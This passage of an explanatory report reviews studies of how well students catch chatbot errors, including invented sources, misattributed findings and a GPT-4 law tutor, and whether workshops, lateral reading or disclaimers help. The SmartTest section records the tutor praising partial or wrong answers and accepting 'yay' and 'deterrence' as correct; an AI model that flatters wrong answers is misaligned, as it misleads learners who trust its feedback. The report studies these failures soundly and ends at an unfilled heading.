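ChatGPT's solution was correct, but the student forgot to recompile the C++ code into a program the computer could run. The old program ran again, which made ChatGPT seem wrong. The student spent more time searching for a bug that didn't exist, which a more accurate model wouldn't have prevented, then copied the same code again, recompiled it and passed.

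Mahmoud uses the term "comprehension debt", from work by Ahmad, for the gap between what students can produce with AI and what they can explain, test and change themselves. Better models could widen this gap, because students have less reason to read code that always works. A student might hand in a correct function that calculates average marks but be unable to change it to exclude absent pupils.

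## What happens in history, economics and other subjects that rest on sources?

A chatbot's errors are probably harder to catch in history than in programming, because a student can test code by running it but has to find and read a source to check a claim about the past. When a UK business school put a wrong ChatGPT answer into graded coursework, only 20% of 211 students identified the error. In a US exercise, seven of 19 high school students handed in at least one source that didn't exist. There is very little other evidence from schools, and nobody seems to have measured how many errors pupils catch in history, languages or literature.

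### What it takes to check a source

A student writing about child labour might ask a chatbot about Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. The answer could contain several kinds of error, some of which take much longer to check than others.

| Problem | Invented example | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A book on mill children, with a page number, that nobody wrote | Search a library catalogue for the title |
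| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | "The 1833 Act banned children under 12 from the mills" | Find the Act or a good summary, and read the part about age |
| The claim has no source | "Most mill owners ignored the Act" | Work out what evidence could settle it, then find and read some |

If she only checks that her sources exist, she will catch the invented book but miss the wrong age limit. The claim about mill owners may be true, but she can't tell from the answer.

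A chatbot can attribute a claim to a real source that doesn't support it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude told him the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He and his co-author had analysed poems that community groups wrote about environmental change, and hadn't studied memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper. A student who searched for the title would have been reassured to find that the paper exists.

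Chatbots also repeat scholars' ideas without naming the scholars, which leaves students with no author to look up. LibreTexts' *Don't Trust AI to Cite Its Sources*, a chapter for college writing students, describes a 2024 test in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did this with a concept from education research.

A student who checks a chatbot's answer online can end up reading another AI answer. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A student who reads only the summary could therefore be using a less reliable source than the chatbot.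 But the test involved propaganda, not school history, and no students took part.

### Invented sources in students' work

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues looked for invented sources in work by 19 US high school students on a university summer course in June 2025. The students had ten minutes to find ten links supporting one side of a debate about whether influencers should meet the same ethical standards as journalists. They could use LLMs on the researchers' website, other chatbots or a search engine.

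Ten of the 19 students either searched for the links themselves or checked every link an LLM gave them. Three checked some, five checked none, and one student's method was unclear. Seven students' lists of sources contained at least one that didn't exist, although every student had agreed beforehand that LLMs can give false information. After a lesson on hallucinations, four students still handed in lists with invented sources.

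The researchers classified each list by its most basic fault, so the result doesn't show how many of the links were invented. They also checked whether sources were too general, irrelevant or not credible, but not whether they supported the student's argument. If a student handed in ten real articles without reading them, the researchers would have missed any that contradicted her argument.

The same students also answered four questions about current events. Eleven of them checked the LLM's answers or used something else instead, but only four were careful in both tasks. If care in one task were unrelated to care in the other, about six students would have been careful in both by chance. With so few students, the difference between four and six means little, but the result gives no sign that some students are careful in general.

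One student with debating experience found searching for articles so easy that an LLM wasn't worth using. Others said an LLM was quicker, even with some broken links. Li and colleagues think some students may not have checked all ten links because it's tedious. These students were motivated enough to spend part of their summer studying AI, so the rate of invented sources could be higher in an ordinary class. But students usually have more than ten minutes for homework, which could lower it.

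### An answer that cited nothing

The Digital Inquiry Group, a US organisation that began at Stanford University, develops lessons in historical thinking and in judging online information. In a pilot study of students using AI to search the internet, it asked them to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) quotes two students. One wrote that ChatGPT "gave a detailed response", and the other praised the answer for covering everything you could think of to ask.

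Both comments are about how much the answer covered, not where the information came from. Historians, by contrast, glance at a document and then look for its author and date before reading it properly, as Wineburg and Ziv explain. But two comments can't show how common the students' approach was, and the article doesn't give the number of students, their ages or the share who noticed the missing sources.

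The group doesn't seem to have published fuller results since. *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (Sam Wineburg and Ziv, 2026) describes for teachers four things students don't understand about AI, but there still seems to be no published figure for how often students spot the errors. According to the Digital Inquiry Group, Wineburg has said there is no indication that students have the skills to check an LLM's answer, though this lack of evidence doesn't prove that they can't.

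The group's research from before ChatGPT suggests that few students look for a source unprompted. The group showed 3,446 US high school students a post with a video and asked whether it was strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primary. Only three found out that the video came from Russia, according to *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI* (Breakstone, 2025). However, the group didn't ask where the video came from, and a student could rightly reject it as evidence without knowing.

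Knowing a lot of history doesn't make someone quick at tracing sources either. In another of the group's studies, people tried to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. Professional fact-checkers took 51 seconds on average, historians 220 and students 318. The fact-checkers left the site and searched for information about it, a method teachers can also teach for checking chatbot answers.

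University students say they mostly notice hallucinations by signs other than missing sources. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), slightly less than half of their comments mentioned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Nearly a fifth were about answers that were too long, too detailed, too general or off the point. Some students did mention missing evidence or citations.

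These signs would help students catch a chatbot that misdated Napoleon by decades, but not one that got the age limit in the Factory Act wrong, because "under 12" seems as reasonable as "under nine" to someone who doesn't know the limit. Length isn't much of a guide either, since some of these students distrusted detailed answers while those in the pilot liked them. In Education Week (2024), Wineburg and Ziv had already criticised teachers who told students to judge AI's answers by their "vibe".

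### A wrong answer in graded coursework

Dang and Nguyen tested whether students could detect errors when their marks depended on it. The 211 participants were second-year economics and management students at King's Business School in London, taking a compulsory course in econometrics, the use of statistics to study economic questions. One part of their coursework, worth 15% of the marks, asked them to evaluate the econometrics in an answer that ChatGPT-3.5 had produced in August 2023 and to ignore its style.

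*Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, by Dang and Nguyen, reports that only 20% of students identified the false content. This is a low rate for students who had been told to evaluate the answer, had their course materials to hand and stood to gain marks. Dang and Nguyen also describe this coursework in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, where they call it a "high-stakes economics assessment". It is not a separate study of an economics exam.

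(In a related paper, Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, write at one point that 20% *failed* to detect the error. The rest of that paper and their other accounts all give 20% as the share who succeeded, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

The students who caught the error tended to have stronger academic records, write better and be better at interpreting results. Skill at applying learned procedures helped less, perhaps because a student can run a regression correctly without being able to tell whether someone else's explanation of it makes sense. The students who caught the error were also more sceptical of AI, but this result is harder to interpret because sceptical students might also have rejected a correct answer.

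After the coursework, all students received solutions and feedback on the AI's errors. On the final exam, students who had missed the error did no worse than those who had caught it. Dang and Nguyen plausibly credit the feedback, but they had no comparison group that went without it. The exam may also have tested skills in which the two groups had never differed much.

Two months after the coursework, the researchers told some students how few of their classmates had caught the error, then surveyed them. Only 43 students answered. According to the paper's text, those who knew the low rate were less confident about detecting errors and more worried about hallucinations. The published averages show the reverse: confidence averaged 3.35 out of 4 among students who had been told and 1.69 among those who hadn't. The researchers may have swapped the column labels, but until they correct the paper,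 the survey isn't good evidence either way.

Econometrics also differs from history in that some of its claims follow from mathematics, and the students could check ChatGPT's answer against their lecture notes. The 20% measures how well they judged an explanation, not how well they could find a source.

Another business school experiment suggests that correcting a flawed answer can be harder than writing one. Students answered a question about one case study from scratch, and for another they evaluated a supplied answer and corrected it where necessary. They scored 28% lower on the correction task, a drop of 23 marks out of 100, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI May Harm More Than Help B-School Students, Study Shows*. That implies a fall from about 82 to about 59. Some of the supplied answers came from ChatGPT and others from students, so the drop doesn't measure harm from hallucinations.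 The lower scores may mean that a weak answer stops people from thinking of a better one.

### A law tutor that had the answers

In *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, Alimardani and Jane (2025) counted a chatbot's errors in criminal law, where students have to name the right legal authority as well as reach the right conclusion. They built a tutor called SmartTest on GPT-4 and tried it in a course at the University of Wollongong, Australia, in late 2023. They gave it the questions and a guide to the answers, and told it to offer hints instead of solutions. Students used it in five trials, for up to ten minutes at a time.

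| Trial | Questions | Conversations | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short criminal case | 39 | 44% |
| 2 | A more complicated case | 43 | 53% |
| 3 | A more complicated case, with longer instructions | 38 | 39% |
| 4 | Short answers that needed some analysis | 26 | 27% |
| 5 | Answers of a few words | 32 | 6% |

Alimardani and Jane used the same model throughout. They improved their instructions as they went, but they attribute much of the drop to simpler questions. The last figure comes from only two conversations, so the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be between 2% and 20%.

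These rates count whole conversations, so they can't be compared directly with the 7% of GPT-4's feedback that contained an error in the Munich statistics exam. If 7% of messages contain an error, and errors are independent, a conversation with eight messages from the chatbot has a 44% chance of containing at least one error. Alimardani and Jane also defined errors broadly. They counted it as an error if SmartTest praised a partial or wrong answer and then gave the right one, because a student might read only the praise.

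Many of the errors were of this kind. One student replied "yay" to praise, and SmartTest accepted it as the correct answer to its next question, about how much a guilty plea reduces a sentence. In the fifth trial, two students answered "deterrence" when the correct answer was "specific deterrence" (discouraging the particular offender rather than people in general), and SmartTest told both they were right. When other students gave the same answer earlier in their conversations, SmartTest corrected them or asked them to try again.

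SmartTest also made an error about a legal source. It asked which law applied to joint criminal enterprise, the rules for people who agree to commit a crime together. When a student answered "The Crimes Act", SmartTest called this a good start. The rules come from past court decisions, but Alimardani and Jane hadn't put that in the answer guide. A tutor with a good guide can still make things up where the guide has a gap, and a teacher can't easily foresee every gap. Alimardani and Jane had sometimes revised the instructions more than 20 times before a class used them.

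Because SmartTest recorded the conversations, the researchers could find these errors afterwards, but their counts don't show which ones students noticed. The class tutors went through the correct answers at the end of each exercise, so the errors may have done little lasting harm.

Alimardani and Jane later used six newer models to replay five conversations in which GPT-4 had done badly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did best, while o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason before answering, did worse. This surprised the economist who runs an AI tutor for an introductory economics course and wrote *We should be cautious about employing AI tutors* (2025). Alimardani and Jane conclude in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* that newer models don't automatically teach better. But five conversations chosen for their faults can't show how often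 a model generally goes wrong, and all six models are now old.

### School history, languages and literature

The coursework and SmartTest studies both involved university students, who had chosen their subject and had lecturers to correct them afterwards. The evidence from school history is mostly anecdotal, like the story of the eighth-graders who wrote down that Moses removed chocolate stains. Some organisations have acted without waiting for better evidence. A US student history contest has banned entrants from using AI to brainstorm or to create their entries, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?*

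Literature may be easier to check than history, because students usually have the main source in front of them. If a chatbot invents a line for Lady Macbeth, a student can search the play and find that it's missing. The student is more likely to miss a real line put in the wrong place. For example, the chatbot might say that Lady Macbeth cries "Out, damned spot!" straight after Duncan's murder, which would show immediate guilt. The line is genuine, but it comes in the last act. Straight after the murder, Lady Macbeth says that a little water will wash the deed away, so an essay that relied on the chatbot would get her development backwards.

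A student learning a foreign language can look up some errors but not others. She can learn from a French grammar book that "si j'aurais le temps" ("if I would have the time") should be "si j'avais le temps", but not whether a French teenager would use the phrase the chatbot suggested for a letter to a friend.

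## Do lessons about AI errors make students better at checking?

Lessons about AI errors can change how students use a chatbot, at least for a few days, but there is little evidence that they help school students catch false statements. After a two-hour workshop in France, 13- to 15-year-olds were more likely to ask a follow-up question when a chatbot had probably given them a vague answer. Most other classroom studies recorded what students thought of AI after seeing its mistakes, not whether they then noticed more of them. Lessons in checking one source against others have worked well for websites, but no published trial seems to have tested them on chatbot answers.

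### A two-hour workshop in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a workshop on 116 students at one French middle school, probably in 2025. Of these, 76 attended the workshop and 40 didn't.

The workshop began with an explanation of how LLMs generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised in small groups on topics that the later test did not cover. Each group received a goal and a first question for the chatbot, and predicted whether the question would produce a good enough answer. They then asked the question and compared the chatbot's answer with the goal. If the answer fell short, they reworded the question or asked another one.

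Two days later, all the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were like those in Abdelghani's earlier study, and each came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Three suggestions included the details the chatbot needed, and three left out something important. The researchers didn't tell students this. For each problem, students used the suggested question or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked a follow-up if they wanted to, and wrote a solution in their own words.

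| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor suggestion | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good suggestion | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor suggestion | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Trained students asked follow-up questions about twice as often as untrained students, which was the clearest effect. They also judged answers more selectively. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a good suggestion than from a poor one, but the difference was larger among trained students.

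It is less certain that the workshop helped students tell good suggestions from poor ones. Trained students accepted 15 percentage points fewer of the poor suggestions and only five points fewer of the good ones, which looks more like better judgement than general suspicion. But the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. Average d′, a measure of how well students told good suggestions from poor ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

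The workshop may have made rejecting a good suggestion less harmful to students' scores. Untrained students scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good suggestion with their own question than when they used it. Trained students scored slightly higher when they replaced one, perhaps because they had learned what a question needs to include. However, based on the published rates, the untrained students rejected only about 25 good suggestions in total, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

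The gain in final scores was small, about one point out of 20, and both groups averaged little more than half marks. Students had the chatbot open throughout, so the scores don't show whether they learned more science.

Some of the gain could come from differences between the groups. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable and didn't test the students in science beforehand. Also, 27 of the students who attended the workshop, about a quarter, were absent on the day of the test. If the absent students were weaker or less motivated, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

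To protect students' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, so they didn't see the answers each student received. They had checked beforehand that the poor suggestions tended to produce poor answers. The results therefore mostly concern insufficient answers, and the study deliberately left out checking facts against other sources. A trained student may ask for more detail when a chatbot gives a vague answer about the phases of the moon, but the study can't show whether she would notice a confident answer that wrongly attributed the phases to the Earth's shadow.

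This also makes it hard to explain why the workshop did better than the short text that failed in Estonia. The French students had two hours and plenty of practice, while the Estonian students read for about four minutes. But the Estonian study tested whether students accepted false answers, which is probably harder to fix.

### What students say they will do

Researchers in two Greek studies showed students ChatGPT's mistakes and then asked for their views. In May 2024, Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, gave 45 students aged 16 and 17 a 45-minute introduction to AI, then 45 minutes of activities with GPT-4o. In one activity, students asked GPT-4o to write a five-question quiz on a subject they found difficult, then to answer its own questions. The aim was to show that GPT-4o can get answers wrong, although students would struggle to spot errors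 in such a subject.

Sivenas and Maragkaki report that 42 of the 45 students believed before the lesson that GPT-4o produced truthful content and never made mistakes. But the only questionnaire they describe came after the lesson, so the students were probably recalling what they used to think. Students who have just learned that a chatbot makes mistakes may exaggerate how much they trusted it before.

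After the lesson, many students said they would use GPT-4o for topics they already knew something about, because they had learned that it makes errors. Thirteen still planned to use it to learn new things and didn't mention that it might make errors.

Sivenas ran a longer version in September and October 2025, with ChatGPT-5 and 109 students aged 16 at three schools. The lessons took about eight hours over three days and included staged hallucinations. Students first saw examples of ChatGPT-5 inventing scientific facts and getting history and geography wrong. They then asked it the same questions and looked up the correct answers. Finally, they tried to find a hallucination on a topic they chose.

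Of the 109 students, 36 volunteered for a short interview. According to Sivenas, 29 of them saw ChatGPT-5 as a way to expand their knowledge but preferred to ask about topics they already knew, so that they could judge its answers. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". The other seven expected to learn new things from ChatGPT-5 and didn't question its answers.

These are self-reports, collected on the last day of a course about AI. Sivenas didn't test whether students kept to their plans or noticed more errors than before. The French workshop gives a good reason for caution, because students' questionnaire answers about AI had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01). Their answers about how well they monitor their own thinking predicted those scores no better.

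Sticking to familiar topics is sensible, since people who know more about a subject seem to be better at catching errors in it. But students can misjudge what they know, as some in Abdelghani's earlier study seem to have done. A student who follows this plan also gives up help where she needs it most. She could look answers up instead, but some of the Greek students pointed out that this takes time.

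Students can easily misunderstand a general warning. In the interviews, all 21 students who worried about accuracy had read ChatGPT's on-screen notice about possible mistakes, but 20 thought it might refer to calculations rather than made-up facts.

### When doubt goes too far

Younger students can also change their views quickly. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two workshops for 26 US middle school girls, probably held in 2023. The girls looked at screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three answers were wrong, and the table shows how many girls marked each of these as correct.

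| Wrong answer | 45-minute workshop (14 girls) | 90-minute workshop (12 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 36% | 67% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a comment | 79% | 67% |

Overall, the girls judged wrong answers to be correct 59% of the time. Presentation seems to have influenced many of the girls. Some trusted the instructions for the line break because ChatGPT had numbered the steps, and others trusted the list of papers because it gave specific years.

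The multiplication results differed because a few girls in the shorter workshop noticed a problem in ChatGPT's working and did the calculation themselves, and others saw them and joined in. Very few girls in the longer workshop did the calculation, and many assumed that a computer would get a multiplication right. Students may therefore check more in a group than alone at home.

The girls became more critical after the researchers revealed the answers. At first they had struggled to think of drawbacks to ChatGPT, but now they quickly named some, such as the danger of wrong medical instructions. Solyst and colleagues call this change "disillusionment", meaning a more realistic view of what AI can do, not a complete loss of trust. The girls still hoped that future AI could help with cancer and world hunger.

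The researchers didn't give the girls a second set of answers to judge, so we don't know whether the girls would have accepted fewer wrong answers, rejected more right ones, or both.

One girl asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't do a multiplication. Her caution is reasonable, but an LLM can fail at long multiplication and still be right about common medical facts. Judging a chatbot by its arithmetic could also mislead a student today, because one that gets every calculation right can still make up a book.

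Lessons about errors can take students from relying on chatbots too much to distrusting every answer, and the Estonian text seems to have pushed its readers towards distrust. If every answer a teacher shows is wrong, a student can get full marks by rejecting everything. Teachers can reduce this risk by mixing in correct answers, as Solyst and colleagues did, and by giving as much credit for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one.

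A student who rejects an answer still needs a correct one, so lessons should teach students how to find it as well as when to doubt what a chatbot says.

Lessons also make errors seem more common than they are. Three of the five answers in the US workshops were wrong, a far higher share than a student would get from a good chatbot today. A student who expects frequent errors may waste time checking at first, then stop after a few weeks of good answers. These studies didn't follow students long enough to show whether this happens.

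### Hunting for errors

Some teachers make evaluating a chatbot's answers the main task. Sivenas describes a pilot study by Bitzenbauer (2023) with 53 German students aged 17 and 18. In two 45-minute physics lessons, the students used an early version of ChatGPT to produce information on topics such as photons and wave-particle duality, then evaluated it.

Questionnaires before and after the lessons showed that most students had become more positive about ChatGPT's usefulness. Bitzenbauer concluded that the activity fostered critical thinking, but students' views of AI can't show whether they got better at finding errors. A more favourable opinion could make them check less.

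Finding chatbot errors live in class has become harder as models have improved, and a class could spend a whole lesson without finding one. A teacher can avoid this by choosing faulty answers in advance. Suppose an introductory physics class has just finished Newton's laws, and as a review, each group judges these three answers (all invented for this example).

| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | A check that settles it |
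|---|---|---|
| "At the top of its flight, a ball thrown straight up has no force on it." | Wrong | With no force on it, the ball would stay there |
| "A 2 kg trolley with a net force of 6 N accelerates at 12 m/s²." | Wrong | Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is 3 m/s² |
| "A book resting on a table has two forces on it that cancel out." | Right | The book isn't accelerating, so the net force is zero |

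The groups decide which answers to accept and explain the physics behind each decision. The first answer is the most useful for discussion because many students share its misconception. The third gives a student who rejects every answer a reason to reconsider.

A teacher can also look for a question that a current model reliably gets wrong and have the class watch the model answer it. GPT-5.1, for example, always chose the same wrong option on two mechanics questions. The teacher would have to retest the question whenever the model changed.

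Most of the support for these lessons comes from the research on erroneous worked examples described earlier. That research is a good reason to use faulty answers to teach maths or physics, but it doesn't show that students will then notice an unexpected error in their homework.

In the US summer course, seven students handed in invented sources before the lesson on hallucinations, and four did after it. The course had only 19 students and no comparison group, so the drop could easily have happened without the lesson.

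### Checking an answer against other sources

Lateral reading, the method the fact-checkers used in the minimum-wage study, means leaving a page to check it against other sources, usually in new browser tabs. Breakstone says other intelligent people instead read the page closely from top to bottom and click on links at random. Fact-checkers also look through the search results before choosing one and ignore pages that aren't worth their time.

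There is good evidence that schools can teach this skill. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports a trial that randomly assigned groups of students, rather than individuals, across an urban US school district. Students practised leaving an unfamiliar website to search for information about it, and became significantly better at judging whether online material was credible. Stanford Graduate School of Education describes the trial as the first randomised experiment with this curriculum in an urban district.

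A 2023 Education Week article, apparently about the same trial, places it in Lincoln, Nebraska. It reports that students whose regular teachers taught them lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices, compared with students in ordinary classes. In a Canadian study that the article also describes, students used fact-checking techniques six times as often after seven hours of lessons. The meaning of these multiples depends on the starting point. A sixfold rise could be an increase from 5% to 30%, which would still leave most students not checking.

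There is much more research on this than on lessons about AI. Breakstone counts 14 studies of his group's approach, with about 10,000 participants in six countries. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) covers 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge sources, with lateral reading as one of four approaches.

But the trials in Nebraska and Canada concerned online sources, not chatbot answers. A student who discovers that a lobby group runs a website about the minimum wage has a reason to distrust the whole site. A chatbot's answer has no author to investigate, so, as Solyst and colleagues point out, the standard advice about finding the author and publisher doesn't work.

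The student has to check individual claims instead. A chatbot's paragraph about the 1833 Factory Act might give the age limit, the permitted working hours and the number of inspectors. The age limit could be right and the other two wrong, so the student may need three searches to check the paragraph.

Several organisations have adapted lateral reading to AI. A student worksheet, *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), starts with a question about something the class is studying. The student types the question into Google and copies a short piece of the AI summary. She then opens one of the sources the summary cites and copies the passage the AI probably used. She repeats this with a second source, then chooses a search result that the summary didn't cite.

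Students can find unsupported claims by comparing the summary with its sources, and the extra search result can reveal something important that the summary left out. Checking every answer this way would take too long, so students also need to learn which claims are worth checking. For example, they probably need to check a date that is central to an essay's argument but may be able to skip a passing remark.

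Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate a chatbot's claims, and Common Sense's *How to SIFT with AI* has them investigate an article written by AI. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a one-hour lesson on evaluating AI answers. These are lesson plans, not trials, so they don't show whether students catch more errors afterwards.

The success of lateral reading lessons with websites is a good reason to expect some benefit with chatbots. Searching for a claim gives a student evidence she can't get by asking whether an answer sounds "fishy", the habit criticised in Education Week. But she still has to decide to search, and she has little reason to do so when the answer is fluent. Lateral reading is also less useful for faulty reasoning. A search can confirm the formula for a slope, but it won't usually show that the chatbot misread the slope in question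 4.

### What schools are teaching now

Schools have started teaching AI literacy without waiting for better evidence. NPR education reporter Lee Gaines calls research on how AI can help students extremely limited (*Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, 2026).

*The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a good example of current practice, a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, in August 2026. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the school-training organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali as "Mail" and Egypt as "Sopth", and the audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration for students who trust AI too much.

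Middle and high school students in the 50,000-student district will learn about AI online and in person. Their course uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that chatbots may invent studies. It teaches students to always verify factual information. Ray Knauer, a high school teacher, also plans to start class discussions with examples of hallucinations and bias.

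The map demonstration resembles the US workshops in which girls became more critical after seeing ChatGPT's mistakes, so it may well change students' attitudes. But a misspelling like "Sopth" is easy to notice. Students could conclude that all AI errors are this easy to see, when a false sentence about Egypt's history would probably be spelled correctly and be harder to notice.

Telling students to verify facts has weaker support, because several students on the US summer course didn't check their sources even after accepting that LLMs can be wrong. The advice is more likely to work if Charleston's students practise following it, as students did in the lateral reading trials. Knauer's discussions resemble one part of the French workshop, but the workshop also included practice with a chatbot, so its results don't show the effect of discussion alone.

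Gecker and Bynum report no test of whether the Charleston training improves students' checking. They also report none for Utah, where the state's AI education specialist, Matt Winters, led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year. That is almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The figure shows how quickly a programme can spread, but it doesn't measure what students learn from it.

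Some programmes focus on skills other than checking. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) describes a module that teaches school students to write better prompts and uses AI to grade them. The researchers didn't compare the module with other ways of teaching AI literacy. Better prompts should lead to fewer insufficient answers, but a student who writes excellent prompts can still believe a false reply.

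It can be hard to tell whether a student is using AI critically. The New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026) describes a lesson in Newark, New Jersey, in which students discussed whether they were steering the technology or it was steering them. Adrian Farrell, 18, said he had taken charge by asking a chatbot to check his maths homework. That can be a good use of AI, but only if he works through any correction himself instead of just accepting it.

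Educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) also reported teaching students to fact-check chatbots. They worried most about students using chatbots without a teacher there to correct false information. One described children going home, seeing a misconception on ChatGPT and believing it because it came from a computer. The French and Greek researchers studied students in school, so their results can't show whether the lessons would help a student working alone at home.

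## Do warnings, stated uncertainty or shorter answers help?

Warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes change how some students use it, but there is no good evidence that they help students tell wrong answers from right ones. Japanese seventh-graders who saw such a warning asked their maths tutor for more hints, although the tutor never made a mistake. University students whose tutor ended every reply with a disclaimer lost fewer marks to its bad advice, but that difference could be due to chance. It would be more useful for a chatbot to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Most tests of that idea have involved adults.

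A good design should make students accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Few studies have measured both.

### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 students aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo in autumn 2025 (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The students practised solving pairs of linear equations, with hints and feedback from a cartoon fox called Maddox. The researchers had programmed all of Maddox's messages in advance, without an LLM, so none contained an error.

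The researchers randomly assigned students to see one of two pop-ups, which appeared each of the three times the tutor, Maddox, introduced a new method. One told students that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other only asked them to read his messages carefully.

Students who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups didn't differ significantly in error rate or time per step.

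The warning can't have improved detection, since there were no errors to detect. It's unclear why the warning led students to request more hints. Students who doubted one hint may have wanted another to compare it with, or the warning may have made them less sure of their own work. Some may have clicked through the hints to get to the answer.

The warned students also asked Maddox, the source they had been warned about, for 45% more hints. If Maddox had been an LLM that sometimes got the algebra wrong, the extra hints could have exposed them to more errors.

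Nagashima and colleagues report no results on learning. They tested students before the practice, but many missed the test afterwards because classes were cancelled. Only 12 students in each of the seven classes got the warning, so the difference in hints needs confirming in a larger group.

### A disclaimer when the advice was wrong

An older experiment, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested what happens when the tutor really is wrong. In March and April 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave a GPT-4 tutor to students on a databases course at a Canadian university, 199 of whom completed the assignment. Before opening the tutor, some students read the full instructions the researchers had given it, some read a short summary of its goals and limits, and the rest read an unrelated text. In each group, the tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer for some students but not others, making six conditions.

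Students first answered a difficult question alone, choosing any number of the five options, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled this question badly, which the researchers hadn't intended. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

| | Disclaimer | No disclaimer |
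|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average number of changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Average words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 |

Only the difference in message length was statistically significant. Based on the published spreads, the disclaimer's benefit could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to almost a fifth of a mark. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. That is a reasonable precaution, but their results don't support their claim that disclaimers improved performance.

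The result also can't show whether the disclaimer helped students judge the tutor's advice. The tutor was mostly unhelpful on this question, so students did better if they ignored it, and a disclaimer that made them distrust everything it said would have seemed just as effective. To tell better judgment from general distrust, the researchers would have needed a second question on which the tutor was right.

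Reading the tutor's instructions or the summary had no significant effect on marks. But students who read the full instructions gained less false confidence than those who read the unrelated text, and were less likely to paste in the question unchanged. Many students wanted someone else to guarantee the tutor's accuracy, and one wanted any mistakes to be the tutor's responsibility "and not on me".

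### General warnings in other studies

ChatGPT's standard warning has worked no better. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Some also saw a prominent version of the warning, which made no significant difference to how far they followed the advice. Because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial measured willingness to take advice rather than skill at spotting errors.

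*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this trial and similar studies, mostly with adults, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs it covered. One of the better results comes from another experiment by Bo, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). A constant disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to rely on an LLM, but only in one of two tasks, a set of questions from the US law school entrance test. Highlighting uncertain words in the LLM's output and withholding its direct answer each reduced over-reliance, but neither made people better overall at deciding when to rely on it.

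General warnings may do little because people already know that generative AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that it does so at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred messages that advised them to check results.

Lower trust may not reduce reliance either. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily, mainly because it was easy to access and they could ask it questions anonymously. This is weak evidence because there were so few students.

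### A chatbot that always sounds unsure

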